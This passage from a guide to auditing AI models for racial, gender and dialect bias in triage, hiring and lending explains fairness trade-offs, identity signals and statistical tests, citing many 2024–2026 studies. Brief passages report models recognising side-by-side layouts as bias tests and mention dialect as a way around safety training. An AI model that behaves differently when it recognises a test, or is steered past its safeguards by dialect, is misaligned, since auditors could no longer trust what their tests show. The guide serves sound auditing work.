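| Share of emergencies missed | 60 of 300 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Share of other patients needlessly referred | 160 of 700 (23%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

The model's estimates are accurate for both groups and it applies the same rule to everyone, but it misses emergencies twice as often in group B and makes needless referrals more than twice as often in group A. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects these numbers:

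FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that needs emergency care, and PPV is the share of referred patients who need it. FNR is the share of emergencies the model misses, and FPR is the share of patients without an emergency whom it refers anyway. For group B, the equation gives an FPR of 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.6, or 10%. Suppose the developer improves the model so that it misses only 20% of emergencies in group B, as in group A, and 60% of its referrals are still correct. The FPR in group B is then 13%, still well below the 23% in group A. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p is not, FPR has to differ.

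Chouldechova was explaining a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its defenders showed that Black and White defendants with high-risk scores were about equally likely to reoffend, while its critics showed that the error rates differed between the two groups. Both were right, because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores in general. Unless prediction is perfect or the underlying rates are equal, a score cannot both be calibrated within each group and have the same average across groups for people with the same outcome.

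Calibration also does not rule out harmful differences between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighbourhood while ignoring income and credit history. The bank's scores can be calibrated by race even though it denies loans to reliable borrowers in poorer areas. In the EQUITRIAGE audit, one model was well calibrated by gender but undertriaged women more often than men in matched cases. Calibration can also hide a poor choice of outcome to predict, such as cost in the care-management algorithm. Testers therefore have to choose which measures matter most for each use. For triage, an obvious first measure is the share of emergencies missed in each group.

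### Estimates and value judgements

A referral decision combines an estimate of risk with a judgement about which mistake is worse. Let p now be the probability that one patient needs emergency care. If a needless referral costs 1 unit and a missed emergency costs k units, the expected cost is 1 − p for referring the patient and k × p for not referring. Referring is better when

k × p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/(1 + k).

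If a hospital considers missing an emergency nine times as bad as a needless referral, its threshold for referring a patient is a 10% chance of an emergency. For a hospital that considers it four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. Weighing the two mistakes differently doesn't by itself make either hospital biased, and a crowded department may have good reasons for choosing the higher threshold.

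A biased estimate is a different problem, which changing k for everyone would not correct. Suppose two patients each have a 12% risk, but the model rates one at 9% because of that patient's group. Under the same 10% threshold, the model refers only the other patient.

A similar error occurs in diabetes screening, but it comes from ignoring race. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) estimated risk from age and body mass index for about 18,000 American adults. Among Asian patients whose estimated risk was 1%, about 2% had diabetes. With a screening threshold of 1.5%, the model would wrongly advise against screening some of them. Like the care-management algorithm, it would still pass a counterfactual test on race.

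In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, Manski (2021) concludes from such errors that leaving race out would harm patients of all races. Coots and colleagues agree that including race makes the estimates more accurate, but find that it helps patients surprisingly little. The screening advice stayed the same for 84% of Asian patients and 97% of Black patients, and those whose advice changed were close to the threshold, where screening is barely worthwhile. They accept that a small benefit may not justify using race if doing so damages trust in medicine. Leaving race out can matter more for other diseases. In *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer Screening Eligibility*, removing race and ethnicity substantially reduced the number of African Americans eligible for screening. The case for using race therefore has to be made separately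 for each disease and decision.

Unequal treatment can also come from applying different thresholds to different groups. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) used hospital records to infer the risk of death at which doctors admitted patients. The estimated threshold was 0.8% for Asian patients and 0.3% for Black and White patients, which suggests that Asian patients had to be sicker to be admitted. Language models can show a similar pattern. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), the average severity rating for the same symptoms was between 7.7 and 8.0 in each of six languages, but the model recommended emergency care in 30% of runs in English and Arabic and in no runs in Hindi or Japanese.

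### Recovering the cost ratio behind a model's advice

Developers rarely tell a triage model how to weigh the two mistakes, but its answers imply a relative weight, k. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) estimated k for six models, each at three levels of reasoning, using 1,248 versions of cases from the earlier test of ChatGPT Health. In separate queries, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and whether the patient should go. They then fitted a curve relating the decisions to the probabilities, found the threshold t that best explained the decisions, and calculated k = (1 − t)/t.

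When the prompt didn't say how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, all the models put more weight on avoiding missed emergencies, but how much more varied widely between models and with the amount of reasoning. When the prompt stated a ratio, GPT and DeepSeek models followed it closely if they used reasoning, Claude models moved toward it but not far enough, and the smallest models without reasoning barely changed.

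ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of clear emergencies while needlessly referring about 10% of other patients. GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered it, was good at ranking patients by risk. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals. Much of ChatGPT Health's problem therefore seems to be its referral threshold. But it also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of needless referrals, so the threshold can't explain everything. The evidence is also limited, because the 64 clear emergencies came from only about four underlying cases, each with 16 versions.

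The recovered ratio depends on the probabilities a model states, and for most of the models these were poorly calibrated. A model that exaggerates every risk will appear to have a higher threshold, and so a lower k, than it really has. The cases varied the patient's race and sex, but Yamin and colleagues did not report separate ratios for each group. A tester could calculate them with the same method. If the model gave matched patients different probabilities, its estimates would be biased. If it gave them the same probabilities but different referrals, it would be applying a different threshold to each group.

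## Choosing how a test signals identity

To compare matched cases from two groups, a tester has to indicate which group each person belongs to. The prompt can state the group or signal it through a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. The choice of signal can change the result, though researchers have often treated the signals as interchangeable. A model that gives "a Black man" and "a White man" identical advice may still respond less favorably to a message written in African American English.

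In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to guess the user's race from prompts containing each kind of signal. The last column below shows how often the models answered "Black" when the prompt contained a Black signal.

| Signal | Where it occurs in real use | What else it conveys | Models that inferred a Black user |
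|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | Fields in medical records and claim forms | Little, but it can make race look relevant to the question | 65% to 99% |
| Name | Account details, forms, case files | Class, age, familiarity, national origin | 0% to 36% |
| Dialect | Users' messages, quoted speech, transcripts | Formality, region, reading level | 0% to 15% |
| Earlier conversation | Chatbots that keep a history | Topic, length, emotion | Under 2% |

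### What each signal adds to the prompt

A label changes only a word or two, so a tester can be fairly sure what caused any change in the answer. Labels suit tests of models that read records, where sex, age and sometimes race have their own fields. They are unrealistic in tests of chatbots, because users seldom mention their race before asking about a rash or unpaid overtime. A model may also treat a label in the user's own message as a request to take that identity into account. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, suggest this as a reason such labels had the strongest effect of the six signals they tested.

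Labels may also make a model more careful. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models 100 everyday moral dilemmas, each about one of four people. One version listed the gender and race of all four, and another replaced the list with a logic puzzle from which the model could work them out. With the puzzle, models were 4.4 percentage points more likely to abandon a choice that had favoured the person, even though they solved nearly all the puzzles. On average the change went against every group, including men and White people, though three models moved the other way. The experiment suggests that labels make models treat people more favourably in general, or that the puzzle makes them do so less. It is weaker evidence of a hidden bias against any one group.

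Tests that swap names come from labour economics. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) recounts a 2004 experiment that sent employers fictitious résumés under racially suggestive names and found large differences in callbacks. A name is easy to change and appears in most case files, but it signals class and culture as well as ancestry. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) showed ten volunteers 30 full names, and the volunteers identified the intended race every time. They also judged the Black names to be lower in social status in 56% of ratings, against 0% for the White names, and assumed in 95% that people with the Hispanic names were born abroad. Four language models differed widely on status, rating between 0% and 93% of the Black names as lower status. The models in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also tended to favour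 more popular names and those typical of older people. A gap in how a model treats "Emily" and "Lakisha" could come from any of these associations.

A model may also fail to infer identity from a name. All four models tested by Morla and colleagues identified the race associated with every full name when given the name alone. But when Tonneau and colleagues put a first name before a question about health, pay or the law, GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black in only 9% to 36% of prompts, depending on the list of names. If a name test finds no difference, the model may treat the groups alike, or the name may have been too weak a signal.

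Dial and earlier conversations are the signals most like what users send a chatbot, but they also change the most besides race. Rewriting a question in African American English changes its grammar, vocabulary and formality. An earlier conversation introduces another subject. In one that Tonneau and colleagues used, a Black man asked about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power. The kind of signal explained 45% of the variation in their prompts' reading level, with dialect lowering it and conversations raising it. Dialect is also an imperfect sign of race, because many Black Americans do not speak African American English and some of its speakers are not Black.

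How easily a model recognises a bias test depends on the test's layout as well as how it signals identity. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, cases from hiring, lending and triage that differed only in the name. When four identical cases appeared side by side with names suggesting four races, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the names came with cases of varying quality, the figure was 2%. Tests that use dialects or conversations never mention a group, so they should be harder to recognise than tests that use labels. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) points out that the wording of a typical bias test could change a model's answers because it is unlike most other text, so a model may not need to recognise the test for its answers to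 change.

### Hofmann's matched texts

Sociolinguists have long studied prejudice against dialects by playing people recordings in two varieties of a language and asking what the speakers are like. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method for language models, using prompts that never mentioned race. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into mainstream English, and a second set of unpaired tweets. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". This "be" follows a rule of grammar. "She be running" means that she usually runs, as the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* explains.

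Two of the experiments used invented criminal cases. In the first, the defendant was accused of an unspecified crime, and the only evidence was a text the defendant wrote. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in mainstream English. In the second, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models had to choose between life in prison and death. They chose death for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the speakers of mainstream English.

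Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which are now old. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained with human feedback. The conviction experiment excluded T5 because its vocabulary lacked the necessary words, and T5 was also the exception to the pattern in death sentences. The percentages are weak evidence of what would happen in a real trial, since no court would decide a case on one tweet, but they show that wording alone could change a model's decision.

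The researchers also checked whether the models were biased against any unusual English. They tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against nonstandard writing could adequately explain the results. They then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback, and rated the adjectives each model produced on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt stated that a person was African American, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When only dialect implied it, the average rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, probably because the feedback had rarely penalised prejudice against a dialect.

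### Names and dialect in 19 newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) compared names with dialect between January and March 2026 in 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model read short texts and answered yes or no to questions about the writer, such as whether the person was hireable. The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers across the models.

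| Question | Black name instead of White name | African American English instead of mainstream English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −0.009 | −0.774 |
| Educated speaker? | −0.020 | −0.688 |
| Hireable? | +0.031 | −0.305 |
| Self-disciplined? | −0.060 | −0.148 |

A gap of −0.774 means that the models answered "yes" 77 percentage points less often. All 19 models gave texts in dialect lower ratings for professional tone and education, though the drop in professional tone ranged from 15 to 99 points. Llama 4 Maverick associated the writer with prison in 22% of its answers about texts in African American English and in none of its answers about the mainstream versions.

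The gaps for names were small, and only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant after correction. On hireability, every model favoured Black and Arab names over White ones, by averages of 3 and 8 points. Most also favoured Asian names, but Hispanic names had no advantage. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected for the kind of discrimination that auditors check most often. An auditor who tested only names and hiring could conclude that a model was fair to minority applicants, or even favoured them.

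For the dialect test, Törnberg constructed only 15 pairs of self-introductions for most of the questions and 20 pairs of messages for the questions about anger and toxicity, using a fixed list of grammatical features such as "ain't" and "gon'". A model might reasonably call a text with "ain't" less professional in tone whoever wrote it, and the test had no informal texts in mainstream English for comparison. Informality does not so easily explain the answers about prison or hireability, where the content was the same and the model was judging the person.

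The texts in the name experiment gave the models very little to judge. In one, the writer says only that they enjoy quiet moments at home and like routine. The list of Arab men's names includes Rajesh, which is Indian. Both experiments relied on American signals, and the names came from voter records in six Southern states, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in other countries.

Still, the difference between the two signals is far too large for these faults to explain easily. Tests of newer models also show little effect from names. None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a difference that remained significant after statistical correction.

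### Stated profiles and side-by-side ratings

Two studies from spring 2026 show how much a dialect result depends on the comparison. Haq and Saldías tested two models, and only Gemma-3-12B refused any prompts. Nearly all its refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Out of about 2,200 prompts in each condition, it evaded 630 when the user's profile said "Black", 116 when the instruction was in African American English with no profile, and 95 when it was in mainstream English with no profile. African American English did not reduce evasions below the mainstream English level, so most of the drop from 630 to 116 must come from leaving out the profile. The study's other dialect, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), had only 16 evasions, which better fits the researchers' description of dialect as a way around a model's safety training.

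This study also used little dialect. It appeared only in a short instruction, which the researchers drafted with a language model's help and checked against linguistic guides. The sentence that followed was always in mainstream English. A user who writes a whole question in dialect gives the model many more dialect cues.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, returned to the 2,019 pairs of tweets from the 2024 study. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. In one condition the model saw each tweet separately, and in the other it saw both versions together. The researchers measured the gap for each trait with Cohen's d:

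d = average difference between paired ratings / standard deviation of those differences

When the models rated tweets separately, all three rated the mainstream tweets as more articulate, with effect sizes (d) between about 0.59 and 0.69, but there was almost no gap for determination. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models rated tweets side by side, the gaps grew for most traits, and in DeepSeek-V3 they were 52% larger on average. Other versions of Llama showed smaller side-by-side effects, so testers should not assume that every model behaves this way.

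Naming the dialect of each tweet in the prompt widened the side-by-side gaps further in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the 2024 finding by Hofmann and colleagues that models were more favourable when the prompt was explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled a piece of writing as African American English. A developer may have trained a model to speak well of African Americans without training it to value the dialect.

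Vohra and Ravikiran's models, by contrast, ranked people with identical cases and different names as equal every time. Only the names differed, so the models had no other basis for ranking one person above another. Two versions of a tweet differ in wording, and a model asked to compare them will probably use that difference. A test in which the model rates one person at a time could therefore underestimate bias in tools that rank job applicants or prioritize claims.

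### Signals that point in opposite directions

Tonneau and colleagues compared all four signals on the same questions. They expanded the medical, salary and legal questions that Kearney and colleagues had used with real conversations to about 14,400, then tested Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 with a total of 14.8 million prompts. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

In eight of the nine combinations of three topics and three models, at least two signals gave clearly opposite results for race, one favouring Black users and the other White users. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, for example, some signals led to more positive answers for Black users and others to fewer. Signals also gave opposite results for gender in eight combinations. The researchers estimated that a test with only one signal would disagree with the majority of signals about the direction of racial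 bias 32% of the time. The majority could be wrong, and it may not reflect the signals that matter most in a given product.

Many of these reversals probably involve small effects. Names and conversations usually produced almost equal results for Black and White users. With up to a million prompts for one signal and topic, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. Dialect and labels more often produced visible differences.

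For each question, the researchers also measured how much each signal changed the model's answer compared with no signal, then correlated these changes. The changes for Black and White users had an average correlation of 0.98 under the same signal, while the changes for the same group under different signals had a correlation of only 0.66. Adding a name therefore changed the answers in much the same way whether the name suggested a Black or a White user. A tester who compared "Tyrone" with no name could mistake the effect of adding a name for an effect of race.

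Dialect tests are open to this mistake because African American English has no exact White counterpart. Tonneau and colleagues compared it with the original questions, so their dialect gap includes any effect of rewording. That effect can be strong. OLMo2-7B never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than any other model's, by about 4% to 8% depending on the topic. Speakers of the dialect get different advice whether race or grammar caused the change.

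Weeber and colleagues found more agreement between signals, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96 across more than 10 million answers. They tested seven models with six signals. Four used a name or a label, placed in either the system prompt (the developer's instructions) or the user's message. The other two used earlier conversations, either real or written by a language model. Weeber and colleagues did not test dialect, which agreed least with the other signals in Tonneau and colleagues' study.

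Part of this agreement arises because they correlated the answers themselves, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated changes in the answers. If a model recommends a doctor for chest pain but not for a paper cut, whoever is asking, its answers will correlate strongly across signals even when each signal has a different small effect on them.

The differences that Weeber and colleagues found between groups again depended on the signal. They found significant differences in 20 of 24 combinations of task and trait (age, gender or race) with a label in the user's message, in 9 with real conversations and in only 1 with a name in the system prompt. For only two of the nine combinations found with real conversations, another signal produced exactly the same differences between groups. Models advised older people to seek medical care over 10 percentage points more often than younger people, but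 only when the prompt stated their age.

### A procedure for choosing signals

1. **Start with the deployed product.** Read a sample of real prompts, or the forms and records that will go into them, and note everything that could reveal a person's group. A triage model may receive age, sex, a name and the patient's own words in a nurse's note. A chatbot receives the user's way of writing, the earlier conversation and perhaps a stored name.

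2. **Use at least two kinds of signal.** One should be a signal the model will meet in use, and a label is often a good second because it changes so little else. If dialect changes the advice and a label does not, wording may be the cause, but the model could also be handling the label with special care. A third signal, such as a name, can help to separate these explanations.

3. **Use several names per group.** Morla and colleagues and Vohra and Ravikiran both used five for each combination of race and gender, and repeated the analysis without each name in turn to check that no single one produced the result. Before the test, ask people what race, class and age each name suggests. Including White names that people associate with lower status helps to separate class from race.

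4. **Give dialects and conversations a fair comparison.** Have speakers of the dialect write or check the texts, and add a version in equally informal mainstream English. Use several conversations per group on similar subjects, so that the test does not compare a chat about cars with one about poetry.

5. **Keep the product's format.** If the model will rank people, show it several cases together, and vary their quality so that the prompt does not look like a test. If it will advise one person at a time, test it that way.

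6. **Compare groups under the same signal and report each signal separately.** Tonneau and colleagues recommend giving the range of results instead of one pooled figure, since opposite gaps can cancel out in an average. It also helps to ask the model, in a separate session, which group it thinks the person belongs to. A wrong guess can explain why a name had no effect, but it is no reason to drop a dialect test, as OLMo2-7B showed.

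A charity testing a chatbot for tenants, for example, could write fifty questions about deposits, repairs and eviction. It could phrase each one in African American English, informal mainstream English and formal mainstream English, then repeat the formal version with ten names per group in the account details. If the chatbot keeps a history, the charity should add real earlier conversations.

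## Separating bias from random variation and test effects

Most chat products pick tokens with some randomness, so a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A tester therefore has to find out how much of the difference between paired cases comes from this randomness. The following example uses invented numbers.

A hospital wants to know whether a triage model treats Black and White patients alike. The tester writes 200 cases and gives each to the model twice, once with a name that suggests a White patient and once with a name that suggests a Black patient. The model marks each patient as urgent or not urgent, and its two answers differ in 36 pairs. It marks 20 of these patients as urgent only with the White name and 16 only with the Black name. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs where the answer changes with the identity signal, is 36 out of 200, or 18%.

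The tester then reruns all 200 prompts with the White name, and the model changes its answer in 30 of them. The noise floor, the share of answers that change when the prompt is identical, is therefore 15%. It would be wrong to report that race changes the advice for 18% of patients, because nearly as many answers change when race stays the same.

### How often models change their own answers

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the noise floor of clinical agents, meaning how often their decisions change when the prompt stays the same. These agents are models that work through a case in several steps, from setting the urgency to prescribing and writing up the visit. The researchers ran each of 16 invented cases ten times and compared every pair of runs for each case. The main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, made different decisions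 in 8.7% of these pairs.

That average combines very different rates. The model's answer changed in 2.2% of comparisons about intensive care, but in 17.9% of those about whether a patient needed caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for the second decision, which may explain some of the variation. All the variation came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, and the other 75 had the same result in all ten runs.

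Five other models had average noise floors between 2.5% and 23.7%. The models with the lowest and highest floors each had about 4 billion parameters, so size did not predict the floor. Sixteen cases are too few to measure each decision precisely, and in a preliminary run with only four, the main model's measured floor was 13.6%. But the differences between models are large enough that testers shouldn't use a noise floor from another study.

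Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token, removed all the variation in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. A model on a commercial server still changed its answer in 2.3% of comparisons. Such servers process many users' requests together, and small rounding differences can change which token is most probable. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the main model's noise. However, a test at temperature zero examines a different system from the one patients will use if the product picks tokens at random. So does a test that uses voting, unless the product does too.

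### Why the flip rate is a poor measure of bias

The obvious next step for the hospital is to subtract the 15% floor from the 18% flip rate and report that race affects 3% of patients. That is also wrong. Suppose the model marks a certain patient as urgent with probability p₀ under one name and p₁ under the other. The two answers differ with probability

p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀)

Two answers to the same prompt differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the noise floor for that name. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that these combine into

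expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (p₁ − p₀)²

If changing the name raises the chance of an urgent rating from 50% to 60%, two runs with the same name will disagree 50% of the time for the first name and 48% for the second. These are the noise floors. The expected flip rate, which is how often runs with different names disagree, is 50%. The ten-point difference in treatment therefore puts the flip rate only one point above the average noise floor of 49%, so a flip rate close to the noise floor is not evidence that the model is fair.

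Measuring the noise floor with only one name, as the invented hospital did, can be even more misleading. If the model marks a patient as urgent 90% of the time under the first name and always under the second, the first name's noise floor is 18%, but the flip rate between names is only 10%. The flip rate is below the floor even though the second name raises the patient's chance of being marked urgent by ten percentage points. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend rerunning both versions in a randomly mixed order and reporting each type of decision separately.

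### Testing the direction

Random variation should change answers in both directions equally often, whereas a bias against one group should push more of them one way. If the names made no difference, each of the hospital's 36 changed answers would be equally likely to go up or down. Under that assumption, a sign test (also called an exact McNemar test) gives a probability of about 0.6 for a split at least as uneven as 20 to 16, so the hospital has no evidence that the model favours either group.

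This test needs only one answer for each version of each case, and it works however much the model's answers vary at random. Its weakness is that opposite biases cancel out. For example, a model might underrate Black patients with chest pain and overrate those with headaches. In simulations by Bellibatlu and colleagues, when every patient's score shifted ten points in the same direction, the test gave a significant result 94% of the time with 300 cases and 44% with 100. When half the patients shifted up and half down, it gave a significant result 5% of the time with 300 cases. Detecting biases that cancel out requires running both versions of each case many times.

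The hospital made one comparison, but testers often compare several groups, models and decisions. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one comparison in twenty will look significant when there is no real difference. Holm's correction adjusts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If the smallest of seven p-values is 0.02, it becomes 0.14. For studies with hundreds of comparisons, testers often use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences they report.

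### What a null result can rule out

A test that finds no significant difference may simply have been too small. Before running one, or at least before interpreting it, the tester should work out the smallest average difference it would probably detect:

smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × s/√n

Here n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the differences between them. The hospital scores a pair as +1 if the Black name raised the patient's urgency rating, −1 if it lowered the rating and 0 if nothing changed. The average is −0.02, or two percentage points fewer urgent ratings with the Black name, and s is about 0.42. The formula gives 2.80 × 0.42/√200, or about 8 percentage points. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

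The hospital's test would therefore probably miss a bias that lowered the share of Black patients rated urgent by five percentage points. Detecting it reliably would take about 560 pairs with the same amount of noise.

To claim that the groups get the same treatment, the tester needs an equivalence test. The test starts with a margin, the largest difference the hospital would consider unimportant. The model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The hospital's interval runs from about 7 points fewer urgent ratings for Black names to 3 points more. The model therefore passes with a margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 5. However, few hospitals should regard a 10-point difference as unimportant.

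The hospital has to choose the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise it could pick 7 points because the data happen to allow it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats margins derived from the data as evidence against larger effects, not as proof that smaller ones are negligible.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends that regulators use equivalence tests, because these put the burden of proof on the company. Under an ordinary significance test, a company can pass by collecting too little data, and a company with a lot of data can fail over a trivial gap. An equivalence test removes both problems, but only if someone has chosen a sensible margin, meaning the largest gap that counts as acceptable.

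### The pain audit of November 2026

Young and Matthews took most of these steps in their audit of pain management. In both studies, they gave models the same case under eight identities (four races and two sexes) and compared the White man with each of the other seven. The prompt either stated race and sex or gave a name. Study 1 tested four small open models on six cases of acute pain, including a kidney stone and a broken thigh. Study 2 tested 17 models, some under more than one setting (such as reasoning on or off), for a total of 24 configurations. All 24 assessed the six cases, and 17 of them also assessed 50 cases that a clinician had written for an earlier test of pain treatment.

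The first version of the cases included the patient's own pain score, and in a pilot the models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their responses. Copied ratings could hardly reveal racial bias, so Young and Matthews removed the score and described the patient's behaviour instead.

In Study 1, no difference remained significant after correction, and changing the patient's identity altered opioid decisions about as often as rerunning the same prompt did. When the prompt stated race and sex, Ministral-3 changed its decision on strong opioids in 17% of reruns of the same prompt and in 19% of comparisons between identities. But six cases were too few to rule out a gap of about 20 percentage points in decisions on strong opioids, so the null result there is weak evidence of equal treatment.

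None of the 1,386 comparisons in Study 2 survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but 672 of them could not have, so the audit was less thorough than the total suggests. Those 672 used the six original cases. Because Young and Matthews treated each case as a single observation, six cases could never give a p-value below 0.031, which is too high to survive the correction. The evidence therefore comes from the other 714 comparisons, which used the clinician's 50 cases.

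| Outcome in the 50 cases | Comparisons | Differences shown to be within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating (0 to 10) | 238 | All within half a point, 237 within a quarter |
| Opioid offered | 238 | 229 within 10 percentage points |
| High dose recommended | 238 | 222 within 10 percentage points |

The result for pain ratings is strong. The opioid results are less informative, partly because nine of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time. This suggests that many cases were too clear-cut to leave much room for bias. The clinician also chose to offer a low dose in every case, so the audit could not show whether a model withholds opioids correctly.

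Six differences remained significant after Holm's correction within a single configuration, all favouring Black patients. They were as large as 0.17 points on the pain scale or about 10 percentage points in opioid offers. All appeared when the prompt stated the patient's race, which fits the idea that racial labels make some models respond more carefully.

The choice of configuration mattered far more than the patient's identity. One configuration recommended the high opioid dose for the White man in 6% of responses, and another did so in 93%. Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when a commercial provider ran it than when the researchers ran a compressed copy on their own computer. The software and prompt format also differed, so compression may not be the cause. Still, a hospital that tests one copy of a model and installs another can't assume that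 the test results apply to the installed copy.

The audit also showed how a single name can create a false pattern. Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than the White man's, but almost all of that gap came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The other identities' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than his, but only 0.01 points higher than those for the other name, Todd Walsh. Young and Matthews did not test this difference formally, and they wrote their hypotheses after seeing the Study 1 results, so they call the analysis exploratory.

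### Names in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the format of a question changes whether a test finds bias. Martin Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026) had reported such an effect in decisions about charitable aid. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models. Most of the requests used 12 applications or patient cases each from hiring, lending and triage, combined with 40 names. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked it in a list of four.

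Because none of the 36 planned comparisons survived correction, it matters whether the method could have detected a bias. To check, the researchers planted artificial biases in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. Its estimates for planted differences of 0.10 and 0.05 were also close, but too uncertain to distinguish either from zero. The method can therefore detect large effects, but not ones as small as those in dispute.

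Equivalence tests show more clearly which effect sizes the null results exclude. For the rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran set a margin of 0.067 positions, the largest difference that the charitable-aid benchmark had found. That is equivalent to one applicant in fifteen dropping by one place.

| Field | Lists of four cases | Smallest detectable difference between Black and White names | Difference of 0.067 positions excluded? |
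|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 750 | 0.074 positions | Yes, nothing above 0.052 is likely |
| Lending | 150 | 0.132 positions | No |
| Triage | 150 | 0.232 positions | No |

The hiring comparison passed the equivalence test even though the smallest difference it would usually detect was slightly above the margin. It could still pass because the equivalence test also uses the estimated difference, which was almost zero. The researchers disclose that hiring had more data because they extended that part of the study after seeing an inconclusive first result.

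In triage, the ranking test would reliably detect only a difference more than three times the margin. A model that moved Black patients down one place in one list out of seven could easily have passed. The triage ratings were much more precise, with a 95% interval for the difference between Black and White names of −0.015 to 0.021 points on the five-point scale. Hospitals can therefore be somewhat reassured about models that rate patients one at a time, but much less about models that rank waiting patients.

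Hiring ratings show that a difference can be detectable but unimportant. Applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on average, and the 95% interval just excluded zero before correction for multiple comparisons. The equivalence test used a narrower 90% interval, and its upper end was 0.084 points, within the 0.090 margin for ratings. Applicants with Black names may have a real advantage, but it is probably smaller than the one found in the charitable-aid benchmark.

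### List order and mismatched cases

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations. List order seems to have mattered about as much as race or gender, though the estimates are too uncertain to establish that it mattered more. If a tester always put the White name first, this advantage would look like racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by putting each race in each position equally often.

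Position can have a much larger effect when a model chooses between fixed options. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested 12 models on questions about social stereotypes. Most were decision models, which return a choice with a probability instead of writing text. Swapping the first two options changed 0% to 73% of answers, depending on the model. The worst results came from general models that had to answer with a single letter.

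Answers can also change by chance when the order is swapped. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared reordered questions with exact repeats in several closed models and found that reordering changed answers clearly more often than repeating in only one, GPT-6 Luna. Before concluding that order matters, a tester should check how often the answer changes when the order stays the same.

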